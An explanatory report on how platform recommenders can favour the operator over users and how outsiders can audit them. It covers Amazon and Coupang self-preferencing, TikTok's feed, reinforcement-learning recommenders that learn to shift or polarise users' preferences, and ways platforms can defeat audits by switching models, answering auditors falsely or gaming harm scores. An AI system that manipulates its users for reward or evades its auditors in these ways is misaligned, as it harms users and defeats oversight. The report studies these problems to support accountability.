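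The user cannot see w. She sees B ranked above A, which could also happen with w at zero if the operator thought B was worth 0.81 to her. From a "sponsored" label she can learn that money played a part, but not how much. A researcher outside the platform can detect w only by knowing how good the items are or by comparing items that seem equally good.

### Amazon's own brands

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw when they searched on Amazon. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics. Their extra prominence was 30% to 60% of what sponsored products received. This fits a positive w, but the products may also have differed in ways the data did not record.

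The same researchers then tested whether shoppers would be better off without these brands (*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025). They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the US and randomly divided them into three groups. The browser extension hid Amazon's brands for one group, an equal number of random products for another, and nothing for the third. The main analysis covers 1,549 people who each chose six household products, such as batteries, socks or toilet paper. One in three participants won a product from their own list, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

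Hiding Amazon's brands reduced their share of the chosen products from 9% to 2%. People picked substitutes with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews (about 19,000 on average instead of 28,000). They did not search for longer, and they did not visit other online shops more often over the next eight weeks.

The researchers also fitted a model of shoppers' choices to estimate consumer surplus, which is what products are worth to buyers minus what they pay. In the model, removing Amazon's brands reduces consumer surplus by 5.5%, and about a tenth of that loss comes from other sellers raising their prices. Moving the brands down to the positions that their features or average appeal would justify also reduces surplus slightly. Some shoppers prefer these brands to the alternatives, and the high placement helps those shoppers find them.

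Amazon can favour its own brands without harming the average shopper because a minority of shoppers want them. In a survey, participants said they would pay $1.75 less on average for an Amazon-brand version of a $25 product, but a sizeable group would pay more. The researchers found no evidence that Amazon adjusted its search results to shoppers' demographics. If everyone sees results in much the same order, moving Amazon's brands down the list helps people who would scroll past them but hurts those who want them.

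These estimates cover only the short run. The model lets rival sellers change their prices, but it doesn't let them decide against launching new products that they expect Amazon to rank low. Farronato and colleagues also set the average price sensitivity from outside data on sellers' margins instead of estimating it. The paper discloses that Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the research was complete.

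### Coupang and its employees' reviews

The Korea Fair Trade Commission obtained internal documents about a similar practice at the online shop Coupang, which it fined 162.8 billion won (about $109 million). The regulator concluded that Coupang had raised the ranking scores of some products and put others at the top regardless of the search results, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Files Lawsuit Against Fair Trade Commission's Fine*. Fixing a product at the top amounts to making w so large that user value no longer affects its rank.

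The regulator counted at least 64,250 products that Coupang had kept at the top at some point between February 2019 and July 2023, according to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*. They were own-brand products and others that Coupang sold directly. Daum's *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results* adds that customers saw the promoted products 43.3% more often and that sales of them rose 76.1%. Some of the rise in sales may have had other causes.

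The regulator said Coupang also had employees write reviews of its own-brand products. Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined '140 Billion+α' for Manipulating Search Rankings to Promote Own Products* reports that 2,297 employees wrote 72,614 reviews of at least 7,342 products, with an average rating of 4.8 stars. That is about ten reviews per product, which can be most of the evidence about a new item. An outside seller who tried this would have to get past the platform's fraud checks, but Coupang ran those checks itself.

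The internal documents show that Coupang knew about some of the effects. According to Daum, one document included the observations that other brands were complaining about Coupang's own-brand products at the top of search results and that out-of-season products placed there made customers uncomfortable.

Coupang appealed, saying that no company anywhere in the world had been fined before over how it displays products. *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (Lee, 2026) reports that a June 2026 hearing centred on whether a ranking should reflect the platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality. Supermarkets put their own brands at eye level without explaining why, but the regulator argues that Coupang led shoppers to believe its ranking was based on objective data. On that view, Coupang's offence includes misdescribing its ranking, whatever value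 of w it was entitled to choose.

### Viewing time as a sign of preference

A social network may have no products of its own to promote, but it earns money from attention. If it estimates user value from clicks and viewing time, it counts behaviour that earns it money as evidence that the user is satisfied. The conflict of interest is then part of the estimate itself, so setting w to zero would not remove it.

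People also watch things they would rather not see. Someone with an eating disorder may watch every video about weight loss to the end, and a feed that treats viewing time as preference will show them more. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act for this reason. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of content brings more of the same. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

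According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks that TikTok did not adequately assess how the feed could draw people into these loops, and that its attempts to vary the feed do not sufficiently reduce repetition. The "not interested" button may not change what a user sees, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to an explicit request to see less.

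Suppose a feed adds 1 point to a topic for each video a user watches to the end and subtracts 5 each time she taps "not interested". She taps the button once, then watches eight more videos on the topic to the end because they upset her and she can't look away. The topic now has 3 points, so the feed shows her more of it, even though her only explicit feedback was that she wanted less.

The Commission suggests that TikTok should:

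- rely more on what users explicitly say they want
- stop using viewing time to choose recommendations
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distort how the platform works and that it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok can now respond formally, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before deciding. If it decides against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

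In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive, and suggested changes to the recommender and to features such as infinite scrolling. This view is part of a wider investigation that began in early 2024. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research and interviews with experts, so it had better information than most outside critics. But people who already feel low may seek out sad videos, so a link between low mood and watching such videos would not show how much harm the feed adds. An experiment that stopped the recommender from using viewing time for a random group of users would give a much better estimate.

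If a platform stopped using viewing time and instead relied on a "not interested" button to rank videos for everyone, it would be open to the kind of flagging campaign simulated with the Kuaishou data, because most people rarely use the button. It could avoid this by applying each person's flags only to that person's own feed.

### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

A feed based on engagement can also change what people want. A recommender can therefore raise its score by shifting people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. There may be more content that matches those preferences, or people who hold them may click more predictably.

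Whether a recommender learns to change its users to get more clicks depends partly on the period over which it maximises reward. A myopic recommender shows whatever is most likely to get the next click. Other recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains them by trial and error to maximise total reward over a long period. They may show items that get fewer clicks now if those items change the user in a way that brings more clicks later. Nobody has to design this strategy, because training will reinforce it if it increases total reward.

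Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote down a way to measure the change. They describe a user's preferences at time t as a vector u(t) and the item she chooses as a vector x(t). Her engagement is their dot product. They then ask how much she would have valued the same items if her preferences had changed only in ways the designer considers safe:

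distance = Σ over time of [x(t) · u(t) − x(t) · u_safe(t)]

For example, let the first number in each vector stand for documentaries and the second for videos of people arguing. Ana starts at (0.9, 0.1). After a year on the service she is at (0.2, 0.8), and she chooses an item at (0.1, 0.9). Her engagement is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74, which looks like success. The item scores only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 by her original preferences, so this choice adds 0.74 − 0.18 = 0.56 to the distance.

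Original preferences are a crude standard because people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second standard, natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the ways a person's tastes would change if they could consider all available content without a recommender's help. They approximate these shifts with how tastes would change under random recommendations. If random recommendations would have moved Ana to (0.7, 0.3), the item scores 0.34 by this standard.

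A test of the idea used simulated users whose preferences tend to drift towards whatever they expect the service to offer. Users whose preferences fell in one region of the space of possible preferences chose much more predictably, and so brought more engagement. Some recommenders maximised engagement alone. The penalised recommenders gave equal weight to three measures: engagement, how well they scored by the users' original preferences, and how well they scored by the users' natural preferences.

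| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one and drove most users' preferences into one small region. Judged by users' original preferences, the items they chose there had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly, so a recommender can do harm even if it looks only one step ahead.

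The penalty worked, although the penalised recommenders' sums are high partly because they were trained on the same three measures. The long-term recommender also lost 30% of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

A real operator can't observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from the items users saw and chose, and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. The model ranked the long-term recommenders correctly, with the penalised one ahead, but it overestimated the manipulative one's sum as 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. When the researchers trained a long-term recommender without penalties entirely on behaviour simulated by this model, the estimate was 7.17 and the true figure 3.36. An operator that relied on such estimates could choose the better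 of two recommenders and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

The measure also depends on which preference shifts count as safe. A teacher who introduces a student to chemistry changes the student's preferences in a way that random reading would not, and the measure would penalise a recommender for doing the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will flag some harmless changes, and they present a flag as a reason to investigate. They also chose a simulation that rewarded manipulation. When they wrote, nobody had measured how often real recommenders shift preferences in undesirable ways.

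### A recommender that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a different test. They compare the strategy a recommender learns with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect the user's opinions. If the two differ in any situation, the recommender is exploiting what they call user tampering. This test requires no evidence about what the designers wanted.

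Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source each time, and earns a reward for every click. The researchers designed the simulation so that users' opinions change only when they see articles from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

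A recommender can get more clicks by provoking a user than by showing her only articles from her own side. Suppose a strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. If she sees 30 left-wing articles, the recommender gets 12 clicks on average. If she first sees seven right-wing articles, and these are enough to bring her to the limit, it gets an average of 0.7 clicks from them and 17.25 from the 23 left-wing articles that follow, or about 18 in total.

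The trained recommender found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it gave them what they now wanted. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists got mostly centrist articles, because the simulation gave the recommender no way to gain from polarising them. The recommender behaved the same way with users who were not in its training.

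A much simpler program earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session, then staying with whichever had attracted the most clicks. Yet the recommender learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. An operator therefore can't assume that training will produce a harmless strategy just because one exists that earns similar rewards.

This is evidence of what the training method can do, but it doesn't show that any platform does it. The simulation had five types of user during training and a single, invented rule for how they change. Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why an obvious remedy is difficult. The operator could reward the recommender according to a fixed model of what the user likes, so that changing her preferences would not increase the reward. But if she developed an interest in politics by herself, the recommender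 would still make recommendations based on her old preferences.

### Traits the user never disclosed

The first phase of that strategy is a way to infer something private. The recommender had no data on anyone's politics, only counts of what it had shown and what the user had clicked. Suppose it is deciding between two of the simulated types, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing, and starts with even odds. The left-wing type clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and the right-wing type on 10%. It shows five left-wing articles, and the user clicks on two and ignores three. The odds that she is left-wing become:

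(0.4/0.1)² × (0.6/0.9)³ ≈ 4.7 to 1

That is a probability of about 83% after five articles. The recommender only has to learn that people with this click pattern respond well to a certain sequence of articles. It can do so without explicitly calculating the probability or storing a label, so a rule against recording users' political views would not prevent this.

The TikTok case may involve something similar. A feed that identifies people who can't stop watching videos about weight loss has in effect identified people who are anxious about their bodies, even if no database records that anxiety. The anxiety makes them both vulnerable and profitable to target, so a system that maximises viewing time will tend to detect it.

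Operators can combine their own data with data from elsewhere. Jeong's *Court suspends Coupang's 201.1 billion won privacy fine* reports that South Korea's privacy regulator found Coupang had collected, without a legal basis, records of what about 11.17 million users did on other companies' websites and apps, and had linked them to members' accounts. Coupang said it used the records to check users' consent and handle complaints and advertising errors, not to target advertisements. A court has suspended the fine while Coupang challenges it. The case shows how much an operator can collect, but not that Coupang inferred anyone's private traits. Field evidence that recommenders exploit such traits is more limited than the evidence for self-preferencing.

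### How much can a feed change political views?

The best measurement of a real feed's influence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active X users in the US to the algorithmic "For You" feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed it.

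Beforehand, 3,759 participants (about three quarters) used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 used the chronological one. The study therefore measures the effect of switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second. The table gives the differences in percentage points compared with people who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
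| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts on X | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.7 to 8.7 points for that row, because relatively few people started on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the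 shift, although the sample was too small to be sure.

Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow to explain why switching the algorithm off would not reverse the effect. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed) and a larger share from political activists. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed because it shows posts from followed accounts. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than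 those of people who had not, though this comparison uses a small sample.

People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who turn off a default setting may differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as caring more about control.

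### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

The main earlier evidence suggested otherwise. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed how much political content those users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

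Gauthier and colleagues dispute that this result shows feed algorithms have little political influence. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and doing the same on X also had no effect. If years of algorithmic recommendations had already shaped whom people followed, a few months without the algorithm would not undo that. This would explain both results, but nobody has confirmed it on Facebook or Instagram by switching the algorithm on for people who had avoided it.

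The Meta study also depended on the company's cooperation. That cooperation provided data and a sample size that independent researchers can't match, but it has raised concerns about how independent such partnerships can be. A platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without the researchers knowing. The X experiment has the same problem, since X did not disclose what it changed in the summer of 2023.

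Studies in which people leave a platform fit the explanation about followed accounts, because leaving removes those accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who stopped using Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, from 2020, people who left reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

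The platforms may also differ. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, called the two sets of findings complementary in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). In his view, an algorithm that maximises engagement amplifies whatever political content is already prominent. That content might not be conservative in another country or on another platform.

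### Why an effect does not prove intent

The X experiment shows that the feed moved opinions, but not that anyone at X wanted it to. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, as one would expect if the formula favours popular posts. If conservative activists were writing the posts that got the most reactions in 2023, a formula with no political content would have promoted those posts. Quattrociocchi regards the change in attitudes as a possible by-product of such a formula.

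The timing doesn't show whether X deliberately boosted right-wing content either. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when the experiment began, but he didn't publicly endorse Trump until a year later. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. The result can therefore be explained without a deliberate change by Musk, though he may still have made one. The experiment compared the algorithm with no algorithm, but to isolate a deliberate political boost, researchers would have to compare X's formula with and without the boost.

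Intent can also exist without measurable harm. If Farronato and colleagues are right, Amazon might deliberately favour its own brands and still leave the average shopper no worse off. Harm and intent need separate evidence. A randomised experiment can measure harm, while evidence of intent comes from internal messages, code that rewards certain authors or products, or a decision to keep a formula after staff have reported what it does. The Korean regulator had documents of this kind, but the researchers who studied X had only feeds, surveys and lists of followed accounts.

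Users may have a legitimate complaint even without proof of intent. The Commission alleges that TikTok assessed risks inadequately and had weak safeguards, so its case could succeed even if everyone at the company meant well. But the Commission must still show how the feed works, and TikTok says it has got that wrong.

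## Can outsiders tell what a platform's recommender really does?

The European Commission could use TikTok's internal data to work out how the app's feed behaves, but researchers, journalists and users seldom have that kind of access. They have to infer a recommender's behaviour from what it shows people or rely on material the platform provides.

### Five ways in

| Way in | What outsiders get | What a strategic platform can do |
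|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The recommendations shown to accounts that researchers control | Recognise the accounts, then close them or show them a cleaner feed |
| Donated data | Feeds that real users saw, recorded by a browser extension or downloaded from their accounts | Redesign pages so that the extension fails, or leave things out of the download |
| Researcher access | Data or experiments that the platform provides | Delay applications, supply incomplete data or change the algorithm during the study |
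| Published code | The ranking steps and formula | Withhold the weights, or run something else |
| Independent audit | A report based on documents, interviews and tests | Narrow the scope and prepare for announced tests |

Test accounts give researchers the most control. They can open two accounts that differ only in stated age, have both watch the same videos, and compare the feeds. But a scripted account doesn't behave quite like a person, and a platform's fraud team has good reason to look for such accounts. If the platform closes them, outsiders can't tell whether it was hiding something or removing fake profiles as it normally does.

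Donated data avoids this problem because the accounts belong to real people. The studies of Amazon's own brands and X's political effects both used browser extensions to record what participants saw. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and browser extensions don't record what people see in phone apps.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases in which research that depended on Meta's cooperation had problems. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data that the company had shared with them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's algorithm had behaved differently before and during a joint study of polarisation. Neither case proves that Meta intended to deceive, but an outsider who relied on the data would have been misled. The same paper notes that regulators usually have to notify a platform before an audit,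 which gives it time to prepare.

### Changing the model after the audit

Even an auditor who gets honest answers learns only about the cases she asks about. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied what a platform can do with the rest. Their theory covers systems that give a yes-or-no answer for each person, so a recommender fits if the question is whether it shows someone a particular job advert. The audit has three stages:

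1. The platform tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as decision trees.
2. The auditor asks about some people and receives the live model's answers.
3. The platform may then switch to any other model of the same type, provided that it gives the same answers for those people.

The last step has that condition because the auditor can repeat her questions. If an answer changed, she would know that the platform had changed its model.

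Suppose the auditor wants to know whether men see the advert more often than women. The service has 1,000 users of each sex, and she checks 100 of each. Half of each sample sees the advert, so she reports a gap of zero. The platform then keeps those 200 answers the same, but shows the advert to all the other men and hides it from all the other women. Now 95% of men and 5% of women see it, a gap of 0.9. The platform could equally have favoured women by the same amount, so the audit is consistent with any gap between −0.9 and 0.9.

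Godinot and colleagues proved that if a model can produce any pattern of answers, the width of this range is always:

range = 2 − (share of men checked + share of women checked)

In the example, this is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. Only the number of people checked in each group matters. Choosing them cleverly, or using earlier answers to decide whom to ask about next, is no better than random sampling, because one person's answer can't be used to predict anyone else's.

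An auditor can infer much more from each answer when the model is rigid. Suppose the platform has declared that its only rule is to show the advert to everyone with at least a certain number of years' experience. If the answer is no for a person with two years and yes for a person with three, the auditor knows the cutoff and can work out the answer for everyone else. The platform can't change any of these answers without contradicting itself or the type of rule it declared.

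To study the cases in between, the researchers used a "dictionary", a model that stores answers for a limited number of people and answers no for everyone else. They simulated 1,000 people, split into groups of 300 and 700. By their formula, a dictionary that stores 50 answers can vary the gap by at most 50/300 + 50/700, or 0.24, even if nobody audits it. When the dictionary could store more than 700 answers, an auditor with 100 questions did no better by choosing the best possible questions than by choosing them at random.

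Real models showed a similar pattern. The researchers tested 500 configurations of four common model types on data about exam results, reoffending and income, and audited a tenth of each dataset. They measured a model's flexibility by how well it could fit random answers. More flexible models left more room for manipulation after the audit. On the income and exam data, the most flexible models left nearly the whole range open to manipulation. The effect was weaker on the reoffending data, where no model could fit random answers well. Simple linear models left very little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets.

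Large recommenders are at the flexible end of this scale, which supports the researchers' view that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions. However, the theorem describes the worst case, and a platform that showed an advert only to men would lose any clicks from women. The theorem also covers only a single audit. A second audit of different people would expose the switch in the example, as long as the platform still answered honestly.

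### False answers during the audit

A platform that recognises an auditor's questions may answer them dishonestly, using a different model from the one that serves its users. If it answers repeated questions consistently, asking again won't expose the switch. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied how much an auditor can detect if she already knows something about what the answers should be.

That knowledge has to be private. If the auditor rejects answers that differ too much from a public dataset, the platform can use the same dataset to find answers that are close enough to pass and show no gap between groups. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know the platform was unfair without asking it anything.

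If the auditor has secretly collected her own data, the platform's best plan is to change as few of its true answers as possible to remove the gap. The paper analyses this plan geometrically. Each complete set of answers is a point, and sets that differ more are further apart. The auditor accepts any point inside a ball centred on her own data. The sets of answers with no gap form a flat surface, and the platform moves from its true answers to the nearest point on that surface, at a right angle to it. The auditor detects this move, called a projection, if it ends outside the ball.

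For example, suppose the ball has a radius of 10 and the surface passes 6 units from its centre. By Pythagoras's theorem, the part of the surface inside the ball is a disc with a radius of 8, since 6² + 8² = 10². If a platform's true answers lie 5 units to the side of the disc's centre, it will land inside the disc and pass. If they lie 9 units to the side, it will land outside the disc, and the auditor will know that somebody has altered the answers.

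If the auditor's own data shows no gap between groups, the surface passes through the centre of the ball. Any move towards the surface then brings the platform's answers closer to hers, so she never detects it. If the surface only touches the edge of the ball, she always detects the move. In between, the probability of detection depends on the number of questions and on the ratio of the surface's distance from the centre to the ball's radius. The paper's formula for this probability assumes that the platform's true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball.

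The researchers then simulated audits of models that predicted whether people in Minnesota had a job, measuring gaps by race, and of models that recognised features such as a smile in celebrity photographs, measuring gaps by gender. The simulated platforms used four existing methods for making models fairer, but applied them only to the answers sent to the auditor.

These platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was the model's entire gap. The researchers then varied the number of questions from 100 to 5,000 and set the auditor's tolerance according to the error rate of the best model they could train. In the smile test, the gap a platform could hide shrank towards zero as the number of questions grew. In the other three tests, the platform could still hide part of the gap however many questions the auditor asked.

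Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models mostly agree and the auditor can set a tight tolerance. It is much harder to predict whether someone will enjoy a video. Two honest recommenders may give the same person very different lists, so an auditor would have to tolerate large differences, which would probably let a dishonest platform manipulate its recommendations considerably without being caught.

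Donated data might help more. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that an auditor would ideally compare the answers she received with unaltered ones from the live system, but they consider this unrealistic in general. Feeds recorded by volunteers come close to those unaltered answers if the platform can't identify the volunteers. The researchers' analysis also assumes that the platform sees every question at once and knows that each comes from an auditor. Questions spread over months and many accounts would be harder to recognise as an auditor's.

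### A better score for the same harm

A platform can also pass an audit without hiding anything if the auditor's measure of harm is easy to game. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out that regulators increasingly treat numerical scores as evidence of compliance. For example, the UK regulator Ofcom has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommenders.

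Suppose an automated detector gives each item a harm score from 0 to 1. The auditor averages these scores, weighted by how often the platform shows each item:

audit score = Σ (share of recommendations × detector score)

The platform passes if the result is no higher than a fixed limit, called the audit budget. But a detector may score versions of the same content differently. A new caption, thumbnail or paraphrase can lower a video's score without making the video less harmful. The table shows part of an invented catalogue from the paper.

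| Item | Harmful? | Detector score | Highest score in its group | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless video | No | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful video 1, original | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful video 1, altered | Yes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Harmful video 2, original | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Harmful video 2, altered | Yes | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Harmful video 3, original | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
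| Harmful video 3, altered | Yes | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

With an audit budget of 0.20, the platform profits most by showing everyone the altered version of harmful video 1. The audit score is 0.15, so the platform passes even though every recommendation is harmful.

Burnat and Davidson propose publishing which versions count as equivalent and giving every version the highest score in its group, which they call the semantic envelope. The altered version of video 1 now scores 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by changing the caption. Its most profitable choice becomes a mix of 92.6% harmless videos and 7.4% harmful ones, which uses up the budget (0.926 × 0.14 + 0.074 × 0.95 = 0.20).

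The new score also provides a certificate. Every harmful version now scores at least 0.85, so if a share H of recommendations is harmful, the audit score must be at least 0.85 × H. For any platform that passes, therefore:

H ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235

At most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful, whatever the platform wants and however it mixes the versions. With the original scores, the same calculation divides by the lowest score of any harmful version, 0.10, so the ceiling is 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of recommendations, which sets no limit.

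Giving each group its average score would also stop the platform from gaining by switching versions, but the ceiling would be 42.1%. The maximum is the lowest score an auditor can give a whole group without scoring any version below what the detector found.

In 500 randomly generated catalogues with the same budget, showing only harmful content was always, or almost always, the most profitable strategy under direct scoring. Under the new score, an average of 11.6% of recommendations were harmful. The platform's gain also fell by 23%, so a real platform would have reason to oppose the change. Another test took its groups from HateCheck, a public collection of sentences for testing hate-speech detectors, but again used invented scores. There, the harmful share fell from 47% to 17%.

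The downside for harmless content is less clear because each harmless item in the main catalogues has only one version. In practice, if a detector wrongly gives one version of a harmless video a high score, all the other versions will inherit that score, and the platform will have a reason to show the video less.

The certificate also depends on a detector that recognises at least one version of every harmful item. If the detector's highest score across all versions of an item is 0.05, the ceiling becomes 0.20/0.05 = 4, which is again meaningless. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such items separately as uncertified.

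Errors in the groups or their labels weaken the guarantee further:

H ≤ audit score / α + η

Here α is the lowest group score of any content labelled harmful, and η is the largest share of recommendations that could go to wrongly labelled versions. An average error rate is not a safe value for η, because even if an auditor has labelled 99% of versions correctly, a platform can still direct all of its recommendations to a wrongly labelled one. To rule this out completely, the auditor would have to check every version in each harmful group.

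The model leaves out other ways to defeat an audit. A platform might lobby for lenient rules on which versions count as equivalent, invent alterations that the published rules don't cover, dispute the labels, or attack the detector. The model also leaves out sampling error and harm that moves from one platform to another. It assumes that the auditor knows what the platform really shows people. A platform that shows the auditor a different feed can defeat the semantic envelope as easily as any other score.

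### Published code and what actually runs

Publishing a recommender's code only partly shows how it ranks items, because the ranking also depends on the trained model, the weights in the formula, the data about each user and any rules applied afterwards. X's published code, for example, leaves out the real weights. Even if a company published everything, outsiders couldn't tell from the release whether its servers run the same system. A shop could publish a formula that gives its own profit a weight of zero and run one that gives it a weight of 0.5.

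Published code is better evidence against a platform than for it. A company is unlikely to invent an embarrassing rule, so the bonus for paying users in Twitter's 2023 code was probably real. The absence of such a rule from a later release is much weaker evidence that the platform doesn't use one.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could supply the missing connection. The platform first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that stops matching if the model or its weights change. It can then prove that the committed model produced a particular list from particular inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) belongs to this line of research and refers to the recommendation algorithm that Twitter released in 2023.

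*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how to prove the last step of a ranking, in which the recommender sorts the scores and keeps the top k. The verifier needs to know that the sorted list contains exactly the original scores and that they are in order. To check the first point, the method turns each list into a product:

P(z) = (z − first score) × (z − second score) × … × (z − last score)

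Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so two lists with the same scores have the same product for every z. Suppose the original scores are 3, 7, 5, and the platform presents 3, 5, 7 as the sorted list. With z = 10, subtracting each score from z and multiplying the results gives 7 × 3 × 5 for the first list and 7 × 5 × 3 for the second, both 105. If the platform had secretly lowered the 7 to a 6, the second product would be 7 × 5 × 4 = 140, and the check would fail.

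Two different lists can give the same product for only a few values of z. The verifier picks z at random from an enormous set of numbers after the platform has committed to both lists, so a cheating platform has almost no chance of passing this check. A second check confirms that each score is at least as large as the one before it. The cryptography lets the verifier make both checks without seeing the scores.

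Such proofs would close the gap in Godinot and colleagues' theory, since a platform could no longer change its model after an audit without publishing a new commitment. They would also make it much harder to show an auditor one model and serve users with another. But a proof shows only that the platform followed its formula, which may still favour the platform's own products. The platform would have to prove separately that the formula gave no weight to its profit, and even then the trained model might have learned the same preference from the data. The platform can also feed false inputs into a correct calculation, such as an inflated quality score for an own-brand battery.

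The main drawback is the amount of computation required. To produce a proof, the platform has to express every operation in the model as arithmetic that a verifier can check, which takes far more work than the ranking itself. Proving every feed of a large social network would multiply that work by billions.

An auditor could reduce the work by asking for proofs for only a random sample of feeds. If the platform used a different model for 1% of feeds, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the platform has to commit to a record of every feed before it learns which ones the auditor will choose.

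Cryptographic audits also need the platform's cooperation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say these audits are more intrusive and technically restrictive than asking questions from outside, and have not yet been adopted. A company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer, so someone would have to require it to cooperate.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to allow some outside scrutiny, though it stops short of cryptographic proof. Pingen (2026) describes the main duties in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, take proportionate steps to reduce them and submit to independent audits. They must disclose the main parameters of their recommenders and offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling. They must also give researchers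 effective access to public data. But researchers can't tell from a public post which users the recommender showed it to, so this access can't replace donated feeds or internal logs.

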